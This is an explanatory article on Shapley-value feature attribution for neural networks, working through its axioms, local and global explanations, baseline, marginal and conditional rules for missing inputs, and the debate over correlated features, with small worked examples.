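# Shapley-value feature attribution in neural networks: local and global explanations

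## What a Shapley attribution is, and what local and global mean

Shapley-value feature attribution is a method for explaining how a trained model, such as a neural network, uses its inputs. It gives each input feature a number, which is that feature's share of the model's output. A feature can be a column in a table, a pixel or block of pixels in an image, or a token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The list of shares is called an attribution. The rule for calculating the shares comes from cooperative game theory, the part of mathematics that deals with dividing the proceeds of joint work. To find a feature's share, one switches the features on and off in every combination, records how the output changes each time that feature is added, and averages those changes.

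The method starts from a question about a single prediction, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. A naive Bayes classifier predicts a 67% chance of survival for her, compared with 32% for passengers overall. Her sex accounts for the whole rise, while her third-class ticket and, slightly, her being an adult lower the prediction. The classifier assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. On a logarithmic scale, its prediction is therefore a sum with one term per feature, unlike a neural network's, and each feature's contribution can be read off directly.

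### One neuron, and two ways of getting it wrong

Here, a network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. If the network sorts inputs into several classes, the user picks one class and explains that class's score. The network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total, z. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

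A single ReLU neuron is enough to show the difficulty:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1)

At x = (1, 1) the total is 2 + 1 − 1, so the output is 2. Two simple ways of dividing this output between x1 and x2 give shares that add up to 3 instead of 2. The first uses the weights, which gives 2 to x1 and 1 to x2 but leaves the −1 unassigned. The second sets each feature to zero in turn while keeping the other unchanged, and measures how much the output drops. Without x1 it drops from 2 to 0, a loss of 2, and without x2 it drops from 2 to 1, a loss of 1.

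Removing one feature at a time can also err in the other direction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression 1 OR 1. If either value alone is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so by this test neither value matters, although together they determine the result. Earlier general explanation methods worked this way. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every subset of the features, including those with several features missing at once.

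### From a network to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, N = {1, …, n}, and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. The owner knows the profit for every possible set of employees and has to decide how much each employee should get. By convention the empty coalition earns nothing, v(∅) = 0, and the amount to divide is v(N), what all the players earn together.

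A network's features can play the part of the employees, but as Chen and colleagues put it, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default." A game is defined for any subset of players, whereas a network needs a number in every input slot, so we have to choose what to put in the slot of an absent feature. The simplest of several options is to take the number from a fixed reference input, called the baseline. The network then runs on a hybrid input, with some values from the example being explained and the rest from the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the neuron above gives the following game.

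| Coalition S | Hybrid input | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0) | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1) | 2 |

When feature i joins coalition S, the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is its marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions that lack it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

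The factorials look arbitrary until one thinks of the features as arriving one by one in a random order. The members of S can come ahead of feature i in |S|! different arrangements and the others can come after it in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements, out of n! orders in total. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S are present when feature i arrives. This gives a second form of the same quantity, an average over all orders O, where Pre(i, O) stands for the features ahead of i in that order:

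$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}(i,O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}(i,O))\bigr]$$

Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the value, described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as measuring a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The coalition is random because the players arrive in random order, and this determines the weights. With three features, the weights for any one feature are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other feature, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. With n features, every size of coalition gets the same total weight, 1/n. If coalitions were instead drawn with equal probability from the full list, the middle sizes would get the most weight, because there are many more coalitions of those sizes.

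Two features can be added in only two orders. If x1 is added first, it raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1, and x2 then raises it from 1 to 2. If x2 is added first, it changes nothing, and x1 then raises the output from 0 to 2. The averages are (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for x1 and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for x2, which sum to the output, 2. The two features also share the constant −1 equally. Whichever is added first loses one unit bringing the neuron to its threshold, and each is added first half the time, so x1 gets half a unit less than its nominal 2 and x2 half a unit less than its nominal 1.

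Hand calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added. Twenty features have more than a million coalitions, which is why much of the literature is about estimating the sum.

### The four properties

The case for this particular average is a theorem that Štrumbelj and Kononenko state with four axioms. The axioms are conditions one might want any fair division to meet, and the Shapley value is the only division that meets all four in every game. Each axiom can be interpreted for a network.

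Efficiency is the condition that the scores add up to v(N). In any one order of arrival, the successive changes add up to v(N), so their averages do too. For a network with a baseline, the scores sum to the output at x minus the output at the baseline. The neuron above outputs 0 at its baseline, so its scores sum to the output itself. If a network output 0.3 at its baseline, that 0.3 would not be attributed to any feature. Adding up scores is guaranteed to give the correct change in output only when all the features are present or all are at baseline. For example, an additive model of the neuron with the scores 1.5 and 0.5 would predict an output of 1.5 with x1 alone and 0.5 with x2 alone, but the true values are 1 and 0.

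Symmetry requires two features to have equal scores if they make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. Their weights need not be equal. At x = (1, 2), the neuron in the running example receives 2 from each feature, its coalition values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and both features score 1.5.

A feature that changes nothing, whichever others are present, must score zero. This is the dummy axiom. With a fixed baseline it covers any input that the network ignores, and also any input whose value equals its baseline value, however heavily the network relies on that input elsewhere. At x = (1, 0) the running neuron gives x2 a score of zero because x2 has nowhere to move. (Under some other definitions of absence, an input that the network ignores can pick up a score through its correlation with inputs that the network uses.)

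Additivity means that if one adds two value functions, coalition by coalition, each player's score in the combined game must be the sum of its scores in the two separate games. This is useful for networks because their last layer normally adds up the outputs of many neurons. Suppose a network's output is f + g, where f is the first neuron and g(x1, x2) = max(0, x2 − x1) is a second one. At (1, 1), g outputs 0. Its coalition values, in the order of the table, are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so its scores are −0.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. The whole network still outputs 2 at (1, 1), but the scores are now 1 and 1. Although g is off at (1, 1), it shifts half a unit of credit from x1 to x2 because the hybrid input (0, 1) turns it on.

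These conditions leave only one possible division because any game is a sum of simple games, in each of which a fixed group W produces a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call these amounts interactions and compute them from the smallest coalitions up, subtracting from each coalition's value the interactions of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In each simple game, the players outside W are dummies and get nothing. The players inside W are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the size of those shares. This equal split is the method's one real decision. By additivity, a player's share in the original game is the sum of its shares in the simple games. For the neuron, x1 alone has an interaction of 1, x2 alone has 0, and the pair has 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. So x1 gets its own 1 plus half of the joint 1, and x2 gets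 the other half, which again gives 1.5 and 0.5.

The attribution depends on splitting the joint amount equally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend this on the ground that the interaction would not exist without each of its participants, which is sensible but perhaps not compelling. In the running neuron, x1 supplies twice as much to the total as x2, so somebody could reasonably prefer to split the joint unit two to one. That would give about 1.67 and 0.33, which also sum to 2. But the value function contains only outputs, not weights, so it provides no grounds for treating the two participants in a joint amount differently.

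The same procedure fixes the earlier failure on 1 OR 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a missing value be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected result is 3/4 when both values are missing. Knowing either value, or both, raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. Each value alone has an interaction of 1/4, and the pair has an interaction of −1/4 because knowing the second value adds nothing once the first is known. Each value therefore gets a score of 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and the two scores sum to the gain of 1/4.

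### Local and global

The game's value function can measure something other than a single prediction. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) lists other options, including how well a model fits its data and how well it performs on data from outside its training set. An explanation is local if the value function measures something about one input, usually the network's output for it, but possibly the model's error on it. An explanation is global if the value function measures something about the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, such as its accuracy or the variance of its output. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) makes the same distinction between set functions (here called value functions) that describe an individual prediction and those that describe the entire dataset.

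The distinction between local and global explanations is older than Shapley values, and linear models show it most simply. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use the model 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the features are on a common scale, the coefficients 2 and −3 describe their importance for the model as a whole, and x2 has the larger effect. The contribution of a particular value is the coefficient times the value's distance from the feature's average, so it depends on the input as well as the coefficient. At x = (1/2, 1/3), x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes −1. The two features matter equally for this prediction but have opposite effects, so the output is 4, the model's average output.

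In the running neuron, the scores 1.5 and 0.5 are a local explanation because they divide the output at (1, 1) and apply only there. At (0, 1), with the same baseline, both scores are zero.

For a global explanation, suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The neuron's four equally likely outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 2, with a variance of 0.6875. Let a coalition's value in the game be the part of that variance it accounts for, which is the variance of the expected output given the coalition's features. Then x1 alone accounts for 0.5625, x2 alone for 0.0625, and the two together for all 0.6875. The Shapley formula gives x1 about 0.594 and x2 about 0.094. These numbers divide the output's variance across the population, 86% to 14%, and do not explain the output for any particular input.

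Local and global scores use the same formula but measure different things. Local scores can be positive or negative and are in the units of the output, while the global scores are shares of the variance and are in squared units. The two can also rank features differently. For example, a blood marker for a rare disease may determine the prediction for the few patients who have it but account for almost none of the variance across all patients.

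### How the value came to machine learning

In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) asked what a game is worth to someone who has the prospect of playing it, and deduced the value from three axioms. He also listed the assumptions he took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory: that utility is objective and transferable between players, that games are cooperative, and that the value function represents a game adequately. Anyone who applies the Shapley value to a neural network makes a version of the last assumption, that a table of outputs for present and absent features captures what is worth explaining about the prediction.

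The Shapley value can be defined by three axioms or four, depending on whether efficiency and the dummy axiom are combined. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's article in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives the original efficiency axiom in a stronger form that covers both. Under this axiom, if the players outside a group T never affect the value of any coalition, the members of T share v(T) among themselves. When T includes every player, this is the efficiency axiom of the later list. If T includes everyone except one player who changes nothing, that player gets zero, which is the dummy axiom.

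A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with the idea of using Shapley values to score the variables behind one prediction. In earlier work, they had retrained the classifier for every subset of features. In 2010 they kept a single classifier and averaged its predictions over possible values of the absent features, which is close to what most users do now. Their 2014 paper extended the method to any classification or regression model and tested it on 122 students. The results suggest that the explanations improved the students' understanding of a model.

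The name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, dates from 2017. A forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had already extended Štrumbelj's method to cover a range of others. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network. Lundberg and Lee proved that within this family only the Shapley values have three properties together. Two of these are local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency, and missingness, which gives zero to features that are absent from the start.

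The remaining property, consistency, takes the place of additivity in the four-axiom version. It requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. In the running example, raising the neuron's weight on x2 from 1 to 2 changes the marginal contributions of x2 at (1, 1) from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2, and its score rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The marginal contributions and score of x1 do not change. The economist H. Peyton Young published the underlying theorem in 1985. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives it in its game-theoretic form, which states that the Shapley value is the only symmetric, efficient and strongly monotonic way of dividing the payout. Strong monotonicity is the counterpart of consistency. This is arguably a better foundation for explanations, because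 it is easier to say why a user should care about consistency than about sums of games. Štrumbelj and Kononenko passed over additivity when they interpreted the four axioms for classifiers in 2010.

All these uniqueness results assume that the game is already fixed. Lundberg and Lee's theorem applies "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning that someone has already decided what the network receives when features are missing. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) separates three independent choices behind such an explanation: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to analyse, and how to summarise the results. Shapley's axioms determine only how to summarise. Sarpong and Commey regard the value function as often the most consequential choice, and the running neuron shows its effect. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1), at which the neuron also outputs 0, changes the scores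 at (1, 1) from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 0. Both pairs sum to 2, and each is the unique Shapley attribution for its own game.

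## Three ways to define a missing input

Most researchers use one of three rules to choose the values that replace absent features. In the formulas below, x is the input to be explained, x_S is the part of x in the coalition S, and S̄ is the set of absent features.

The simplest rule, which the running neuron has followed so far, takes the missing numbers from a single baseline x′:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S})$$

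The marginal rule uses a random input X from a background distribution, usually the training data, and averages the network's output:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\,]$$

In practice, one takes a few hundred rows of the training data, copies the absent features from each row into x, runs the network on each hybrid input and averages the results. The copied values come from the same row, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the features kept from x. For example, a hybrid patient can have the weight recorded in x and the body mass index (BMI) of someone half as heavy.

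The conditional rule averages only over inputs that agree with x on the features in the coalition:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

If the coalition contains weight but not BMI, the conditional rule uses only BMI values found among people of that weight, as Chen and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey. Under the marginal and conditional rules, the average output over the data replaces the baseline output, so the scores add up to f(x) minus that average.

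If the features are statistically independent, so that knowing some reveals nothing about the others, the marginal and conditional rules give identical scores. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove that for a linear model, marginal scores equal baseline scores when the baseline is the feature averages, even if the features are correlated. They prove the same for multilinear models when the features are independent. These models can multiply different features together, but their output is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed.

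A ReLU network is usually neither linear nor multilinear. Suppose the two inputs of the running neuron are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The neuron outputs 0.5 at the average input, (0.5, 0.5), but its average output is 0.75 because the ReLU replaces the negative total at (0, 0) with 0. For the input (1, 1), using the average input as the baseline gives scores of 1 and 0.5, while the marginal rule gives 0.875 and 0.375.

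### How the reference changes the ranking

In that example, x1 ranks above x2 under both rules, but other choices of reference reverse the order. The table gives the neuron's game at (1, 1) for two baselines and for a background that contains both with equal weight.

| Reference | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
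| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| both, equally | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All the scores in the table are correct. The scores in the top row add up to the difference between outputs 2 and 0, and those in the middle row add up to the difference between 2 and 1. Since x1 already equals 1 in the baseline (1, 0), it cannot account for any of the second difference. The bottom row is the average of the other two because a marginal value function is an average of baseline value functions and Shapley values are additive. The two baselines rank the features in opposite orders, which the average does not show.

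Zero is a common baseline, but its meaning can depend on how a feature is arbitrarily coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender as one of its features. If the person's gender is coded as 0, gender gets a score of zero. Swapping the codes and adjusting the model to match leaves every prediction the same but changes the score to −10. Using the average of the data as the baseline removes this dependence, but it compares the person with somebody half male and half female.

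Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see the freedom to choose a baseline as partly an advantage. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't change her age. If the baseline has the same age, age scores zero and the explanation covers only things she could change. They concede that someone then has to choose the baseline and interpret the scores relative to it, and that sometimes no single baseline is the obvious choice. For those cases they suggest averaging over random baselines, which is the marginal rule.

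The background distribution is also a choice. Some earlier methods drew each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi show the effect with the model x1·x2 on data where (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. The average output is 0.5 over the real data, and drawing the two features separately lowers it to 0.25. At (1, 1), the model outputs 1, so the attributions sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

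### A feature that the model never reads

The marginal and conditional rules come apart when features are correlated, and most clearly when one feature copies another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a model that simply returns its first input, f(x1, x2) = x1. In their data x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. At (1, 1) the two rules give these games:

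| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The games differ only in v({2}). Under the marginal rule, x1 can still be 0 or 1 when x2 is fixed at 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional rule, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The conditional rule therefore gives x2 half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

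This doesn't breach the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns players in the game v, and x2 does change v. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axiom as a condition on the model, requiring that an input that can never change f score zero. Baseline and marginal scores always meet this condition, but conditional scores can fail it. Fumagalli and colleagues show how far the sharing can go in a simulation with four features, one of which is noise that plays no part in the target. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, learning the noise feature alone moved the expected output as much as learning any of the others.

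The marginal rule also has a drawback. To find v({2}), it runs the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. This does no harm for f = x1, but it can for other models. Because x2 always equals x1, the model 6·x1 − 5·x2 gives the same output as f on every input that can occur. Its conditional scores at (1, 1) are therefore the same as f's, 0.25 and 0.25, but its marginal scores are 3 and −2.5, compared with 0.5 and 0 for f.

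### The dispute over correlated features

The dispute arose because Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined v(S) as a conditional expectation but computed the marginal one, on the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this substitution as an error. They warned that it can produce "very wrong explanations" even of a linear model, and they extended Lundberg and Lee's estimation method to dependent features. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal expectation was correct and the conditional definition was wrong, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP by computing the conditional expectation instead.

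Their argument rests on the difference between seeing and setting, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise with his do-operator. Seeing that x2 is 1 tells an observer something about x1. Setting x2 to 1 tells him nothing about x1, because he chose the value himself. Janzing and colleagues separate the real properties of a person from the numbers that somebody types into the model. Whatever causes what in the world, the typed numbers cause the output, and one can overwrite one of them and leave the rest alone. If we set the inputs in S to x_S and leave the other inputs to vary as they normally do, the expected output is

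$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,] = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\,]$$

which is the marginal value function. This is why many authors call marginal scores "interventional".

The experiments by Janzing and colleagues are less convincing than this argument. They used linear models and treated α_j·(x_j − E[X_j]), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, as the correct score. For a linear model that is the marginal score by definition, so the conditional version could not have scored better. Aas and colleagues have the opposite problem, since they measure accuracy against "true" Shapley values that are conditional.

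Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to estimating a conditional expectation by averaging over the training rows that exactly match x on the known features. If every value in x is unique, as measurements with many decimals tend to be, knowing any one feature leaves x as the only match. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the model's output for x and the average output. Since each feature is first equally often, they all get the same score whatever the model does. Using data on 442 diabetes patients, they fitted a linear model that used three of ten features, and the matching method gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. Counting near matches changed the scores by an amount that depended on how near they had to be. A smoother estimator avoids the problem with unique values, but the conditional rule would still give credit to unused features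 even with perfect estimates.

They also argue that conditional scores are not linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of their scores. In their example, x2 scores about 22.5 in the model x2², 0 in the model x1, and about 13.25 in x1 + x2². But the combined model has both features as players, while each smaller model has only the feature it uses. If both features are players in all three models, x2 scores about 11.25 in x2² and about 2 in x1, which add up to 13.25. This objection is therefore much weaker than the one about unused features.

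Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for baseline scores. Its conditions refer to the model as well as the game: linearity, symmetry, the restated dummy condition, independence from units of measurement, and a rule that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its score. Some technical conditions aside, only baseline Shapley values meet all five. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

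Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case for the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. Marginal hybrids often fall outside it, where the network has not been trained, and Frye and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its overall marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. The trick is the same as in 6·x1 − 5·x2, because when other features nearly determine sex, a network can treat men and women differently without using the sex column.

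Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden bit, except that in 1% of the points the first five features read the opposite bit. A tree-based detector identified these outliers perfectly. An explanation was correct if those five features had the five highest scores. Marginal explanations failed in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two thirds with the most, while conditional explanations failed far less often. Marginal hybrids combine ordinary points that have opposite hidden bits, so the calculation creates new outliers. This test is better evidence than the tests on linear models because the right answer does not come from either formula. However, the answer does come from the data, and the conditional scores were computed from the exact distribution, which is never available in real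 problems.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a conditional score for a protected attribute could make a model look biased even if it never uses the attribute. Frye and colleagues worry that a marginal score of zero could make a biased model look unbiased. Both worries are justified, because marginal scores address whether the model uses the attribute, while conditional scores address whether its predictions carry information about the attribute. An auditor may need both scores, since either question can matter when checking for bias.

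Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal scores are true to the model, conditional scores are true to the data, and the general choice between them depends on the application. They use linear models, where the difference is easy to see. Consider the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If only x2 and x3 are correlated, with correlation ρ, the expected value of each given the other is ρ times the other's value, and the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the conditional scores of x2 and x3 both approach 2.5.

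To illustrate explaining the model, Chen and colleagues trained one to predict loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest score, and the predicted odds of default fell much faster with marginal scores than with conditional ones. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the formula, because a marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change produced by replacing that feature with its average. To illustrate explaining the data, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes the lasso had ignored. But marginal scores also reflected the correlations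 better when the model was trained with a different penalty, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, so a biologist could change the model instead of the explanation.

This compromise is still disputed. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists Aas and colleagues among those who hold that only the conditional approach agrees with the standard axioms of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional values throughout, arguing that the other two rules overemphasise a model's algebraic structure. The case for choosing a rule to suit the question still seems stronger, since a developer debugging a network needs to know which inputs it actually uses.

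### Causal and asymmetric versions

Neither rule uses any knowledge of why features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Tom Heskes and colleagues, brings it in by setting features in the world and not just in the computer:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,]$$

The formula looks like the one that Janzing and colleagues use, but here changing one feature also changes whatever that feature causes. Heskes and colleagues derive the scores for linear models with two features. If the features are correlated because of a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and causal scores equal marginal ones. If each feature influences the other, causal scores equal conditional ones. If only one influences the other, causal scores follow a different formula from both.

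Asymmetric Shapley values change the average instead of the value function. They use only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects. The copied-feature model, f = x1 at (1, 1), shows what each version does with the same model and the same data:

| Why x2 equals x1 | Causal scores (x1, x2) | Asymmetric scores (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |

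If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal 1, so x2 should get some credit even though the model doesn't use it directly. The asymmetric version gives x2 all the credit because it always adds x2 before x1, and adding x1 then doesn't change the output.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticise both the older rules and these replacements. If x1 causes x2, they argue, conditional scores credit x2 for raising the expected value of x1, even though x2 has no influence on x1. Asymmetric scores avoid this but give a cause no credit for its interaction with its effect. In the running neuron with baseline (0, 0), keeping only the order x1, x2 gives scores of 1 and 1 instead of 1.5 and 0.5, so x1 loses its half of the joint unit. Sun and colleagues propose giving credit to the arrows of the causal diagram instead of the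 features. All these methods need such a diagram, and Chen and colleagues object in their survey that nobody has one in the vast majority of applications.

### Estimating a conditional expectation

Baseline values require one run of the network per coalition, and marginal values require one run per background row. The conditional rule is harder because the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must be approximated for each coalition, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Exact matching fails because too few rows match, as Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out. Chen and colleagues' survey gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, whose exact height few other people in a dataset will share.

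One remedy is to weight each training row by its similarity to x on the known features. Aas and colleagues calculate a distance that accounts for the scale and correlation of the features, turn it into a weight that shrinks as the distance grows, and use these weights to average the outputs of the hybrid inputs. The user has to choose how fast the weights shrink, and with many known features even the nearest rows are far away.

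Another is to assume a shape for the distribution. If the features follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ, the expected values of the absent ones are

$$\mathbb{E}\,[X_{\bar S} \mid x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

For a linear model, one can put these values directly into f. For a neural network, one must draw samples from the conditional distribution, run the network on each, and average the outputs. The formula takes little compute, but the scores can be very inaccurate if the data are not close to normal.

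Frye and colleagues instead train a second network, either a generative model or a surrogate. The generative model learns to fill in the absent features given any subset of the others, and the original network then runs on the completed inputs. The surrogate receives an input with some features hidden and learns to predict the original network's output for the full input. If training minimises the squared error, the surrogate's best prediction is the average output among inputs that share the visible features, which is v(S). The survey favours these two approaches, and says that the surrogate is easier to train and more accurate in practice. It also points out that outside simple synthetic cases the true conditional expectations are unknown, so an estimate's error is hard to judge.

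### Seven removal methods on the same house prices

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, measured how much these choices matter on real data. They trained a model on home sales in King County, Washington, and explained its predictions with seven existing removal methods. An automatic search selected a tree-based model, so the results do not come from a neural network. Two of the three authors work at the property company Zillow, and the paper proposes its own method, which explains the prediction for each home by comparing it with a similar home.

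To compare the seven methods on one scale, Xu and colleagues took 500 random pairs of homes and divided the difference in the score for floor area by the difference in floor area, which gives a price per square foot.

| How the method fills in absent features | Mean score per square foot |
|---|---|
| zeros | $94.74 |
| feature averages | $149.43 |
| uniform draws over each feature's range | $169.82 |
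| marginal, all training data | $172.08 |
| marginal, training data condensed into clusters | $259.86 |
| conditional | $233.55 |
| TreeSHAP, an algorithm specific to tree models | $157.95 |

The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest, though the model and feature are the same. The values also vary widely from pair to pair, with standard deviations between about $214 and $270. For one home of 1,360 square feet, the marginal method scored the floor area at −$97,000 and the conditional method at −$316,000. Part of that gap is probably because a small floor area tends to come with other things that lower a price, and the conditional score includes their effects.

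The two marginal rows use the same definition, but one takes the whole training set as background data and the other takes a summary of it. They differ by $88, more than the $61 between the full marginal and the conditional method. A user who reports "marginal Shapley values" without describing the background data therefore omits a choice that mattered more in this case than the choice between marginal and conditional.

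## What masking does to a trained network

The baseline and marginal rules produce many hybrid inputs whose values never occur together in real data. Training does little to control the network's outputs for such inputs, yet Shapley scores depend on those outputs. Even when the baseline is a real input, only two of the 2^n coalitions, the empty and the full, are certain to give the network a real input.

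An example with two features shows the consequence. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1. We can compare the neuron from the running example, f = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1), with the linear model g = 2·x2.

| Input | Occurs in the data | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 2 | 2 |

The two models agree on every input that can occur, so they can't be told apart using real data. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores at (1, 1) are 1.5 and 0.5 for f, but 0 and 2 for g. The rankings are opposite only because the models differ on the two inputs that never occur.

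Many other models give the same outputs on the data. Adding c·(x1 − x2) to f changes no output there for any number c, because x1 − x2 is always zero. But it changes the scores to 1.5 + c and 0.5 − c, so any two numbers that sum to 2 are the scores of some model with these outputs. More generally, if d hidden quantities determine n features, the features satisfy n − d constraints, and one can add any of these constraints to any of the n inputs without changing the model's output on real data. Frye and colleagues calculate that the resulting family of models has n(n − d) dimensions. For an image of 784 pixels determined by 20 hidden quantities, that is almost 600,000. Anyone who controls the training can choose among such models, and so can use a model's behaviour off the data to make its scores deliberately misleading.

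### Lost information and the reaction to the mask

When masking changes the output, two effects are mixed together. One can separate them on paper by inserting the conditional expectation of the output given the visible features:

$$f(x) - f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) = \bigl[f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]\bigr] + \bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing information, and the second is the effect of the mask itself on the network's output. In the example, keeping x1 = 1 and masking x2 loses no information, because x2 must also be 1. The expected output is still 2, so the first bracket is zero. The drops from 2 to 1 in f and from 2 to 0 in g therefore come entirely from the mask itself.

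The second bracket can matter even when the masked input occurs in the data. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common, the average output is 1. But f and g output 0 when both features are masked, because a masked value is the same as an actual zero in their input.

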